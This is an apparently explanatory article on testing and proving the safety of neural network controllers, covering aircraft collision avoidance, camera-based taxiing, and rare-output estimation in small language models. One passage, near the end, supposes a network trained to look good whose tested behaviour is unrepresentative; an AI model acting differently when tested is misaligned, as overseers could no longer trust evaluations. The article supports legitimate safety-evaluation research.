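Rounding the inputs to the collision-avoidance network leaves few enough to run them all. Its properties can therefore be proved from its outputs alone, whereas proofs about networks normally require the weights. The method does not depend on the network's size or type, but it would be infeasible for camera images, which have far too many possible values.

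Within a minute, the search found collisions in the rounded system. When Bak and Tran replayed the same encounters with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, a slow drone begins to turn as soon as the intruder comes within range but cannot get out of the way in time. In a second, more worrying encounter, the drone is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back, causing a collision that would not have happened otherwise. In a third, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, when the intruder's direction passes from −π to π. Both values mean directly behind the drone, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

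Bak and Tran do not report running the original table on these encounters, so the collisions may come from the policy in the table, the networks' imperfect copy of it, or both.

Bak and Tran obtained a proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Most drones can't fly that fast (roughly 590 to 710 knots), and they found another collision at 964 feet a second. The proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs in flight, which the original does not. It also checks for collisions only once a second, while two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet a second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half that time. Bak and Tran say the method can be extended to cover the time between checks.

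Researchers have had more success with simplified systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports proofs of closed-loop safety for two systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. Bak and Tran note that earlier work on one of them, HorizontalCAS, fixed the speeds of both aircraft, used smaller networks and took 227 hours of processor time. With the same fixed speeds, their method proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in about a minute, so the difficulty evidently lies in covering the full range of speeds.

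Another approach is to prove a property of a single step instead of analyzing a long encounter. Engineers look for a set of collision-free states and prove that, from any state in the set, the controller's next action leads to another state in the set, so a system that starts in the set never leaves it. One of the VNN-COMP problem sets contains tasks of this kind, with the controller and the equations of motion combined into a single network. These tasks have two to six state variables, and no one has yet completed such a proof for the full ACAS Xu.

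### Simulated encounters and stress tests

Engineers assessed collision avoidance with simulations before anyone tried to prove properties of the networks. They drew 1.5 million encounters from a statistical model of how aircraft fly, added sensor errors, and counted near mid-air collisions. Bak and Tran cite a rate of about one in 10,000 for the original networks. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X is significantly safer than TCAS by this measure and also has a better alert rate. But like Waymo's crash record, this average can hide particular dangers, such as the turn back into the intruder's path.

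Bak and Tran tested how well random simulation finds such cases. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, this time without sensor errors and with starting conditions spread evenly over the whole range. Batches averaged 17 collisions when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude and 0.07 when their altitudes converged, so about 93% of batches of the second kind would contain none. By the rule of three, a batch with no collisions would support the true claim that fewer than two encounters per million end in collision.

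The random search missed collisions involving faster drones and slower intruders, so its results could mislead an engineer about which encounters are dangerous. In its 150 million encounters at the same altitude, every collision involved a drone flying no faster than 452 feet a second and an intruder flying no slower than 928. The backward search found collisions with a drone at 882 feet a second at the same altitude, and with an intruder at 390.

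Adaptive stress testing looks for failures that are both real and likely. A learning program controls the chance events in a simulator, such as sensor errors and pilots' reactions, and tries to cause a near mid-air collision. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains how this works for ACAS X. The simulator is too complicated to control directly, so at each step the program only chooses the seed, the number the simulator uses to generate its random events. The program receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability of what happened, and an infinite penalty if the encounter ends without a collision.

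Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program ranks the most likely path to a collision highest. Five events with a probability of one in ten each have a combined probability of one in 100,000, while two events with a probability of one in a thousand each have a combined probability of one in a million. The program therefore ranks the path with five common events above the path with two rare ones. The attackers in Go were not steered towards likelier paths, because every win counted equally.

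The stress tests targeted the version of ACAS X that advises pilots, so they did not test the 45 networks directly. The method would suit the networks well, since it needs no access to weights and can include the noisy sensors and turning intruders that Bak and Tran left out. Engineers can use the failures it finds to identify which ordinary mishaps to guard against.

Simulations and closed-loop proofs both depend on a model of how aircraft and pilots respond, and engineers check that model in flight. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes scripted test flights in which crews fly a small number of encounters, always far enough apart to be safe. ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, then spent nine months in an operational evaluation across the United States. If flights like these showed that a real aircraft turns more slowly than the model assumes, engineers would need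 to redo both the simulations and the proofs.

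## Steering an aircraft on the ground from camera images

An engineer can give a range for each of the five measurements that the collision-avoidance networks take in, but nobody can write down which images a camera might produce for a network that steers from them. Researchers have tried several ways around this problem on TaxiNet, an experimental system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. Boeing built it for a project of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Other groups later trained smaller networks for the same job, so the studies do not all use the same weights.

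### One steering decision

A camera on the right wing looks ahead along the runway. From each image, the network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, p, in metres, and its heading error, θ, the angle in degrees between its heading and the direction of the runway. A hand-written rule then sets the steering angle. In several of the studies, the rule is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

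Let positive values mean "to the right". If an aircraft is 5 m right of the centreline and points another 10 degrees to the right, correct estimates give φ = −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1 degrees, a turn to the left. The studies model its motion as

change in p per second = v × sin θ,

change in θ per second = (v/L) × tan φ,

where the speed v is 5 metres a second and L, the distance between the front and back wheels, is 5 metres. In the example, the aircraft turns left at about 8 degrees a second. The network produces a new estimate every second. By then, the aircraft has drifted out to about 5.5 m but points only 2 degrees away from the centreline, and the next command turns it inwards.

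Persistent errors are more harmful than errors that vary from image to image. If the network always estimates that the aircraft is 2 m further left than it is, the aircraft settles 2 m to the right of the centreline, because it stops turning when the estimates of p and θ are both zero. A constant error of 2.5 degrees in θ shifts the aircraft by about 1.5 m, the maximum that Boeing's main requirement allows.

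### Which images can a runway produce?

The smaller networks take a greyscale image of only 8 by 16 pixels, but with 256 shades per pixel there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images. No formula identifies those that show this runway from a given p and θ.

The camera image depends on the aircraft's position and heading, but also on the height of the sun, clouds, rain, tyre marks, worn paint, and whether the camera sees a dash of the centreline or the gap between two dashes. Proofs of local robustness help little here, because a shadow moving across the runway changes many pixels by a lot.

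### Looking for failures in a flight simulator

Testers can leave the set of images undefined and let a simulator draw them. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested Boeing's network this way in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). They used VerifAI, a toolkit that chooses test conditions, runs a simulation for each, and records by how much the system met or missed a requirement. The flight simulator X-Plane drew the camera images and moved the aircraft, so the network's outputs affected the images it received next. This closed loop is missing when testers replay recorded images.

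Each run lasted 30 seconds. VerifAI set the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. The aircraft could start up to 8 m from the centreline and point up to 30 degrees away from it, so the team relaxed Boeing's rule. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first ten seconds and then stay within that distance.

The Berkeley researchers did not know at first which images Boeing had used for training, so they could not target gaps in the training data. They later trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments. In more than 4,000 random runs with the copy, the aircraft met the relaxed rule 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

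The team plotted the results against each condition and found several causes of failure. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. About 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings, the aircraft veered off completely. Performance was also erratic on clear afternoons, even though the picture was bright. The team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon, and guessed that it was causing the problem. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. Output-level testing can therefore help find the causes of failures as well as count them, if the tester controls the conditions and can change one at a time.

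The team then retrained the network on new simulator images, keeping the training set the same size for the first three new versions below.

| Training images | Met the relaxed rule | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New random sample of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New sample, spread more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| New sample with extra images near the intersection and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |
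| Random sample, then 20% more random images | 85% | not reported |
| Random sample, then 20% more from conditions that had caused failures | 82% | not reported |
| Random sample, then 20% more from the intersection | 73% | not reported |

The last row is a regression in the sense used in the driving examples. The developers added images of the situation the network handled worst, and the share of successful runs fell by nine points. The version with 86% does better near the intersection but worse than the two versions above it on the rest of the runway.

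Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing never intended to deploy. The percentages also depend on how the team sampled the test conditions. An aircraft rarely begins to taxi 8 m from the centreline at an angle of 30 degrees, so the failure rate in normal use could be much lower.

### Small disturbances, one after another

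In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) trained one of the smaller networks, with 32 ReLU units. At first it looked far better than Boeing's. In 400 simulated runs with four kinds of cloud, between 9 am and 3 pm, the aircraft was never more than about 1 m from the centreline after 20 seconds. The aircraft started no more than 5 m and 20 degrees off the centreline, and these conditions were easier than those in VerifAI's tests.

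The researchers then looked for disturbances to the images that would drive the aircraft more than 10 m from the centreline. They used adaptive stress testing, which had already found likely failures in collision avoidance. A direct search would have had to choose 128 pixel changes every second, so the search program chose only a size δ and a direction, left or right. A solver then used the network's weights to calculate which pattern of pixel changes, none larger than δ, would push the steering furthest in that direction.

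With pixel values from 0 to 1, the search found no failure at δ = 0.027. At 0.028, or about seven of 256 shades, it found a sequence of disturbances that took the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 seconds. At 0.04, constantly pushing the aircraft to one side took it off in 11 seconds. At 0.035, constant pushing was too weak, but the search found a sequence that turned the aircraft one way and then swung it off the other side. Checking single images would not reveal this failure, because it depends on the order of the disturbances.

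The disturbances darkened the lines at the edge of the taxiway and had the most effect when the aircraft crossed the centreline in the gap between two dashes. Julian and colleagues replayed the sequence from other starting points and found that the aircraft left the taxiway only if it crossed at a gap, which gives a developer a specific problem to fix.

It is less clear whether these disturbances are likely. The search scored a disturbance only by its largest change to any pixel, so it treated a calculated pattern as being as likely as random speckle of the same size. Random patterns were much weaker. When the researchers replaced the solver with the most harmful of 5,000 random patterns at each step, with δ = 0.035, the aircraft stayed within 5 m of the centreline. The search result is good evidence of a weakness that an opponent could use, but weaker evidence about the effects of dirt or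 glare.

### A guarantee from 381 runs

A tester who can describe the disturbances as random can get a statistical guarantee for the whole closed loop. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) did this for a TaxiNet controller with the steering rule above. The simulated aircraft started 5 m off the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees, and random noise altered every pixel. The team wanted to know whether the aircraft had at least a 90% chance of being within 1 m of the centreline after 100 m of taxiing.

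The number of runs comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It limits the chance that a measured distribution differs anywhere from the true one by more than ε:

chance ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²),

where N is the number of independent runs. Setting this chance to β and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.1 and 99.9% confidence (β = 0.001), N ≥ ln(2,000)/0.02 = 7.601/0.02 ≈ 380.05. The team therefore needed 381 runs, which took two hours. This number does not depend on the network's internals or size. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 38,005 runs, or more than eight days at the same speed.

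The controller failed the test. The team had to widen the limit by 0.9 m, to 1.9 m, before it contained 90% of the measured runs. Because that measured share may be 10 percentage points too high, the result supports only an 80% probability that a run stays within 1.9 m. A second method, which needs 126 runs, widens the limit until it contains all of them. This gave a limit of 2.25 m, which supports a 90% probability at 99.9% confidence.

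These guarantees apply to one starting position, one kind of noise and one simulator. If the noise on a real camera comes in patches or lasts for several frames, the team would have to simulate that noise and rerun the test.

### A generator in place of the camera

Sampling leaves the starting positions between samples untested. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) sought a proof that covered every starting position. (Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex, is a different researcher.) The team reused the small network of Julian and colleagues, with the new steering rule, and replaced the camera with a second network that generates runway images.

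The second network, called the generator, takes in p, θ and two other numbers, z₁ and z₂, and outputs a picture of 8 by 16 pixels. The extra numbers account for differences between pictures from the same position, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. The team trained the generator on 10,000 X-Plane images as part of a generative adversarial network. Because solvers could not handle the generator's design, the team trained a simpler network to copy it.

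Joining the generator to the controller produces a single network with four inputs, p, θ, z₁ and z₂, and each has a range that an engineer can state. The proof then has these steps:

1. Divide the possible states, with p from −11 to 11 m and θ from −30 to 30 degrees, into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. Each of the 16,384 cells is about 17 cm wide and half a degree high.
2. For each cell, have a solver find the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell can lead to, with any allowed z₁ and z₂.
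3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could enter next.
4. Follow these links from cell to cell.

To show that the aircraft stays on the runway, the team marked all cells more than 10 m from the centreline as unsafe, then repeatedly marked every cell with a link to a marked one. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell cannot leave the runway. In the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, and probably has no room to turn. A mark does not prove that the aircraft will leave the runway, because step 3 rounds outwards and may include cells that the aircraft can never enter.

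To show that the aircraft returns to the centre, they started with all cells within 10 m and 10 degrees of the centreline and followed the links forwards. The set of cells the aircraft could occupy shrank to a small region around it and stopped changing after 16 seconds. So the aircraft reaches that region from any of these starts and stays there.

The proof allows z₁ and z₂ to take the worst possible values at every step, so it covers every sequence of images the generator can produce, including abrupt changes that a real camera would never record. In this respect, it is stricter than any number of simulated runs.

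### How much of the real runway the proof covers

The guarantee transfers to a real aircraft only if the generator can draw every picture that the real camera could take, and if the equations describe how the aircraft moves. Katz and colleagues state the first condition openly and measured how well the generator meets it. For each training image, a solver found the most similar picture that the generator can draw for the same p and θ. They calculated the distance between the two as

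√(sum over all pixels of (difference in brightness)²).

A distance of 1 is equivalent to one pixel changing from white to black. The chosen generator came much closer to the training images than an alternative that had learned to draw only the gaps between centreline dashes. This measure can help reject bad generators, but it compares the generator with the images it learned from, so new images could lie further away.

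Even a small distance between a generated picture and a camera image may matter, because the network can steer differently on the two when they look almost identical. In the stress test, changing each pixel by at most 0.028 was enough to take the aircraft off the taxiway. Over 128 pixels, that is a distance of at most 0.028 × √128, or about 0.32. This figure is not a threshold for this proof, because the stress test used a different steering rule and disturbances chosen to cause harm.

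Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tested the same steering rule on the same runway by sampling and found that the aircraft often ended more than 1 m from the centreline after 20 seconds. Their images contained pixel noise, which the generator does not produce, so the proof does not cover them and the result does not contradict it.

The training images came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. The proof would therefore not cover the conditions that caused Boeing's network to fail: early mornings, afternoon shadows and the intersection. All the images came from the X-Plane simulator rather than a real camera, so even a perfect generator would reproduce only simulated images.

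The generator produced strange images when z₁ or z₂ was close to −1 or 1, so the team restricted both to values between −0.8 and 0.8. This made the proof easier but meant it covered fewer images. The team found that the restriction barely affected the distances to the training images, which suggests that the excluded images were mostly artefacts. Still, if a team can narrow the set of images after seeing a proof fail, it needs an independent check that the narrower set is still wide enough.

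Within these limits, the proof is useful because it shows that the network and the steering rule will not send the aircraft off the runway from some untested position when given ordinary simulator-like images. It does not cover unusual images, where the other tests found most of the problems.

### Larger networks and weaker guarantees

Katz and colleagues' method overestimates the set of states the aircraft can reach, so much that it can fail to prove safe systems safe. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) identifies two causes. First, the method finds the extreme steering angles for a whole cell and applies them to every state in it, as if the aircraft furthest to the right might receive the command meant for the one furthest to the left. Second, it expands the set of reachable states to whole cells after every step.

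They addressed the first problem by combining the equations of motion with the networks, so that each state keeps its own steering command. They addressed the second by calculating two steps at once before rounding. Starting from one cell, the old method allows 55 cells after two steps and the new one allows 25. Starting from the whole set, the old method settles on 661 cells around the centreline and the new one on 240. The counts are smaller because the new proof describes the same aircraft behaviour more precisely.

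Cai and colleagues needed the improvement to prove anything about a simulated car that brakes for a stopped vehicle and uses larger, more modern networks. When they rounded after every step, they could not prove any state safe, even one with the car almost stationary and 60 m from the stopped vehicle. That car moved less than 2 cm in a step, but the cells were 0.6 m wide and rounding allowed it to be anywhere in the next cell, so after about a hundred steps it could have reached the stopped vehicle. With three steps at once, they proved 2,669 of 10,000 cells safe. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 others, and 3,868 remained undecided.

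Having the controller act five times a second instead of twenty reduced the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, but braking became slightly worse, with 4.4% more unsafe cells in simulation. A system can therefore become easier to prove safe while becoming slightly less safe. Cai and colleagues also kept the braking generator's four extra inputs within 0.01 of zero, which probably allows little visual variety. They acknowledge that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

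In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) use a different kind of generator for simulated driving. Their system, SEVIN, includes an autoencoder, a network that compresses each 80-by-64-pixel image into eight numbers and then reconstructs it. They group the compressed images by steering command, draw a boundary around each group, and prove, for example, that the controller steers right for everything inside the "right turn" boundary. Each proof took less than two seconds, and most took less than one.

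These proofs concern single images, and Parameshwaran and Wang leave the closed loop to future work. The proofs are also partly circular, because the formal definition puts an image in the "right turn" group if the controller already steers right for it. The proof shows that the controller also steers right for the images in between, but it can't show that right was the correct direction. Tests with altered images were more informative. One controller violated a property at every brightness range tested, and the other violated two properties when brightness varied from 50% to 150%.

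Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, give up certainty about the starting positions but keep it for the images. They draw N starting states at random and, for each, try to prove safety over a fixed number of steps for everything the generator can draw. If the proof succeeds for V of them, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new random start is safe is at least

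V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

Here δ is the permitted chance of error, not the size of a disturbance. With 2,000 starts and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.03, so if all 2,000 proofs succeeded, at least 97% of starts would be safe. Ma and colleagues also train the controller to make such proofs succeed more often, and report considerably higher guaranteed probabilities than for three earlier training methods.

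Their theorem explicitly addresses the gap between generated and real images. It assumes that every real image lies within a distance ε of one that the generator can produce, and requires the proof to cover everything within ε of the generated images. This is a clear improvement in principle, because researchers can try to measure ε. The evidence for the assumption is weaker. The researchers searched for the generator's closest match to each image in a test set and reported the average squared error, which fell as they gave the generator more extra inputs. But the theorem requires a limit that holds for every image, and the average can be small even if a few images are far from their closest match.

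Ma and colleagues also tested a model car with a real camera in a miniature city, using 400 images that they labelled by hand. This extends the method beyond simulated images, though a model city has little of the variety of an airport. All their images were greyscale and low-resolution, which they list as a limitation.

### Using geometry or limits on error

For some tasks, an engineer can calculate the picture instead of training a network to draw it. In a simple camera model, the width of an object in the image is

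width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width / distance.

In images from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a runway 30 m wide spans 30 pixels from a kilometre away and 50 pixels from 600 m. Similar calculations give the position of each corner in the image from any point on the approach. This geometry suits landing because a runway is a flat rectangle with known dimensions. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) lists several proofs based on such geometry, including some for landing and drones.

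Calculating images from geometry removes the doubt about whether a generator has learned all the camera angles. Geometry determines where the runway's edges appear, but not how bright they are in fog or whether rubber has covered the paint. According to Mitra and colleagues, the geometric methods assume an environment without random variation. Katz and colleagues object that complicated scenes often have no exact formula for computing the picture from the aircraft's position. The approach therefore works best when shape matters most, and it is least suited to the shadows and hidden markings that caused problems for TaxiNet.

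Mitra and colleagues describe another option, perception contracts, which doesn't require describing the images. A contract limits how far the network's estimates may be from the true values in each state. Engineers use standard methods for systems without learned components to prove that the aircraft is safe as long as the estimates stay within the contract. They then test how often the estimates do so. For taxiing, a contract might allow errors of 1 m in p near the centreline but only 0.5 m near the edge.

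This lets engineers prove the claim about steering exactly and measure all the uncertainty about images in one test. The rule of three applies to that test if the images are a fair sample. Researchers have used such contracts to find the ranges of daylight and sun angle in which an automated landing system is safe. A related method, applied to taxiing, calculates the probability of leaving the taxiway from how often the network confuses one position with another.

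### When a monitor should take over

None of these methods covers every image, so engineers can add a runtime monitor that detects when the network is unreliable and switches control to a fallback. The fallback can be simple on the ground, because a taxiing aircraft can usually stop.

Fremont and colleagues' trials of Boeing's system show that a monitor could help, although they did not test one. They reran the failed cases with the true values of p and θ in place of the network's estimates, and the aircraft met the relaxed rule every time. The steering rule was therefore sound, and all the failures came from the network. A backup with accurate estimates from another source would have prevented them if it had taken over soon enough.

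An aircraft on the centreline that turns 10 degrees away at 5 metres a second reaches Boeing's limit of 1.5 m in less than two seconds, after one or two new images. It takes about 11 seconds to reach the edge of the runway, 10 m away. A monitor that enforces the 1.5 m limit therefore cannot wait for several images before it acts, although one that only has to keep the aircraft on the runway can.

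The hard part is detecting the error. Mitra and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot simply compare the estimate with the true position, because the system does not know the true position in operation. It has to use indirect signs:

- **Conditions.** A monitor with a map and a clock could take over at runway intersections or in early morning light. This catches only the causes that testers have already found.
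- **Unusual images.** The monitor could measure how far an image is from familiar ones, much as the learned dashboard monitor does for warning lights. It might notice a hidden centreline, but the disturbances in the stress test changed each pixel by only a few shades.
- **Inconsistent estimates.** At 5 metres a second, an aircraft within 30 degrees of the runway's direction can move sideways by at most 2.5 m in a second. If the estimate of p jumps by 4 m, at least one of the two values is wrong.

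The last check cannot detect a constant error. The aircraft that settled 2 m to the right of the centreline had steady, plausible estimates of zero. To detect such an error, the monitor would need a second source of position, such as satellite navigation, that is accurate to well under 2 m and does not depend on the camera.

Researchers can also derive the monitor from a proof. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that analyses the steering rule and the aircraft's motion, but not the network, to find which sequences of estimates guarantee safety. A monitor can then watch for any other sequence. It does not need the aircraft's true position because the safety conditions depend only on the estimates.

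A good monitor does not make up for a network that fails often, and the best retrained version still broke the relaxed rule in 14% of runs. To reduce undetected failures to one run in 10,000, a monitor would have to miss no more than one failure in 1,400. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would require the monitor to catch every one of about 4,200 independent failures. The monitor would also interrupt at least one run in seven, and an aircraft that keeps stopping on a runway creates a new hazard.

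Retraining changes which failures the monitor has to detect. After the first retraining, performance no longer depended on the time of day, and a search for the remaining failures concentrated on the intersection and the first 200 m of the runway. A monitor that took over in early morning light would then have caused needless stops. One that covered the start of the runway and the 400 m around the intersection would have been active for 600 of the 2,000 m that the team tested.

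## Language models examined with and without their weights

Researchers could hope to prove something about the runway networks because they take in small pictures and have few weights. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or parts of words), scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation, and adds one of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of only ten tokens. Large models have billions of weights, and nobody can write "harmful answer" as an inequality. Researchers therefore can't produce a full proof, but they can still measure how much access to the weights helps. They can take a model small enough to run billions of times, count how often it does something rare, and see which method comes closest to that count with far fewer runs.

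### One output in a million

Gabriel Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, did this with transformers, the usual type of network for language models, with only one, two or four layers. They specified exactly how to generate random inputs, then estimated how often the model would give a particular token its highest score. The tokens were harmless and stood in for outputs that a developer would want to prevent.

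Wu and Hilton measured the true rates by running the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. The estimation methods were limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. An output that occurs once in a million inputs has about a 6% chance of appearing in that many random runs, so plain sampling usually estimates its rate as zero. The measured rates are also rough for the rarest outputs. An output that occurs once in a billion inputs turns up about four times in 4.3 billion, so its measured rate could easily be off by half.

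Importance sampling draws inputs that are more likely to produce the target, then corrects for having favoured them. If p(x) is the probability of an input in ordinary use and q(x) its probability under the altered draw, the estimate from N draws is

(1/N) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the draws that produced the target.

Suppose a prompt consists of three words, each drawn from the same list of 100, and only one combination triggers the target. Its true probability is one in a million. The tester instead draws the triggering word half the time at each position, so the full combination comes up in one draw out of eight. Each time it does, it counts for

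(1/1,000,000) / (1/8) = 0.000008.

If 130 of 1,000 draws produce the target, the estimate is 130 × 0.000008 / 1,000, or 1.04 in a million. Plain sampling would need more than 100 million runs to be as precise.

But the tester has to know which words to favour. Suppose 1,000 other combinations also trigger the target, and none of them has a favoured word in its place. The true rate is about one in a thousand, but the tester's 1,000 draws would miss all of these combinations about 88% of the time, leaving the estimate near one in a million. A thousand ordinary random prompts would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Importance sampling is correct on average over many runs, but a single run can be badly wrong without any sign of it.

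Wu and Hilton's samplers used gradients, and therefore the weights, to find promising inputs.

Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs instead of searching for one that triggers the target output. It records the activations just before the output and estimates how often similar activations would produce the target. One version splits each set of activations into two parts and recombines them. Suppose the model produces the target when the two parts add up to more than 10. In 1,000 runs the largest total is 9, but one run has a first part of 6 and another has a second part of 5. Pairing every first part with every second part gives a million combinations. If only this one exceeds 10, the estimate is one in a million. With 65,536 runs, there are 4.3 billion combinations, which matches the number of runs Wu and Hilton needed to measure the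 true rates.

Recombination assumes that the two parts vary independently. If the first part is large only when the second is small, 6 and 5 never occur together and the estimate is too high.

Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. This is good evidence that access to the internals helps in estimating rare outputs, because both of the better methods used it. In these small models, searching for bad inputs, using the weights to guide the search, worked better than looking at activations.

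### Is it worse to guess too high or too low?

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error was

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1,

where q is now the true probability and p the estimate. This is infinite when p is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A developer who needs an estimate doesn't have the true probabilities and can't make that adjustment.

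The measure also penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates. It still uses the true probabilities, but only to score the estimates.

Parulekar and Liu also propose a new estimator, which breaks one very rare event into several more common ones. For example, the program might start with 1,000 sets of activations. It keeps the 100 that come closest to producing the target, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and varies the copies slightly. It then repeats this with a stricter cut-off. If it reaches the target after keeping a tenth six times, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The program keeps the varied copies close to typical activations using a statistical model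 fitted to ordinary ones. If that model is wrong about extreme activations, the program may count some that no text would produce, or miss some that text does produce.

When errors in both directions counted about equally, the new estimator beat recombination in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better, because its estimates tend to be too high. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of estimator should depend on its use. That is sensible for a developer deciding whether to release a model, since a false alarm wastes time and a missed danger may do much more harm. But if a method wins because its estimates are always high, they provide little information about the particular model.

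### A shorter proof for a network that finds the largest number

None of these estimates is guaranteed. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) looked for guarantees in even simpler transformers, which had one layer and learned to pick the largest of several numbers. They used mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what computation a network's weights carry out, and turned the explanations into proofs that a network is right on at least a certain share of inputs. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, a checking program takes in the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case limit on performance.

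A simplified network shows why an explanation helps. It takes in four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them would prove how accurate it is, but the proof would be long. Suppose someone discovers that the network gives each number a weight 2.5 times that of the number one below it, then outputs the number with the largest total weight.

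A checker can confirm the pattern with 63 comparisons between neighbouring weights. If none of the other numbers is exactly one less than the largest, each has at most 1/2.5², or 0.16, times the weight of the largest. Three of them together have at most 0.48 times its weight, so the network outputs the largest. This condition holds for 63⁴ + 1 of the inputs, so the network is right at least 93.9% of the time.

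The true accuracy is higher, at about 99.9985%. The network fails only on the 252 inputs where the other three numbers are all one less than the largest, as in (7, 6, 6, 6), because three weights of 1 add up to more than one weight of 2.5. A slightly longer proof gives the exact accuracy by counting how many of the numbers are one less than the largest. The short proof treats all inputs with at least one such number alike, so it has to assume that they all fail.

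Gross and colleagues found the same trade-off in real networks. Understanding a network better allowed shorter proofs, and more faithful explanations brought the proven limit closer to the true accuracy. This gives researchers a way to grade explanations, which is otherwise largely a matter of judgement. An explanation that sounds plausible but leads only to a proof of 20% accuracy has left out part of how the network works.

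Trained weights never match an explanation exactly, and the small differences have no pattern that a proof could use. Suppose 1,000 weights each differ from the explanation by up to 0.01, and the output depends on the sum of the differences. If their signs are random, the sum will typically be around 0.3 or less. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the differences have the same sign and add up to 10. The bound for the next layer starts from that exaggerated range and widens it further. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle. They could not shorten one part of their proofs by much, and admit that they learned nothing qualitatively new about the networks from the proofs.

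*Evaluating Explanations* lists two later applications of the method, from 2024 and 2025, but nobody appears to have produced such a proof for a language model that people use. Gross and colleagues suggest seeking guarantees about the typical case instead of the worst case.

### Estimates without a single run

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit group where Wu and Hilton did their work, has taken this route. Its aim is to calculate how often a network does something from its weights, at least as accurately as random sampling would for the same amount of computation. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

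10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

A tester can measure the probabilities of the three conditions separately with about three million runs in total, whereas observing the catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the probability of the catastrophe only if the conditions are independent. If one underlying cause makes all three hold together, the probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

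ARC therefore wants methods that never assume a network's untested behaviour resembles its tested behaviour. Suppose a network answers "yes" on 100 random inputs. Someone relying on sampling would infer that it nearly always answers "yes". Someone using a method of ARC's type would count those 100 answers but conclude nothing about the other inputs until they had found a reason in the weights. This seems too strict for an ordinary program, but it makes more sense for a network whose training rewarded it for looking good, because its tested behaviour may be unrepresentative.

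ARC's best result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, plain stacks of layers like those in ACAS Xu, with random weights and random inputs. The method estimates a network's average output by tracking how the activations are distributed, instead of running the network on particular inputs. For example, if a unit's input z follows the standard bell curve, the average of max(0, z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from a thousand samples would typically be off by about 0.02. The method makes calculations like this for a whole layer, including how the units vary together, and passes the result to the next layer. It can also track higher cumulants, which describe how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

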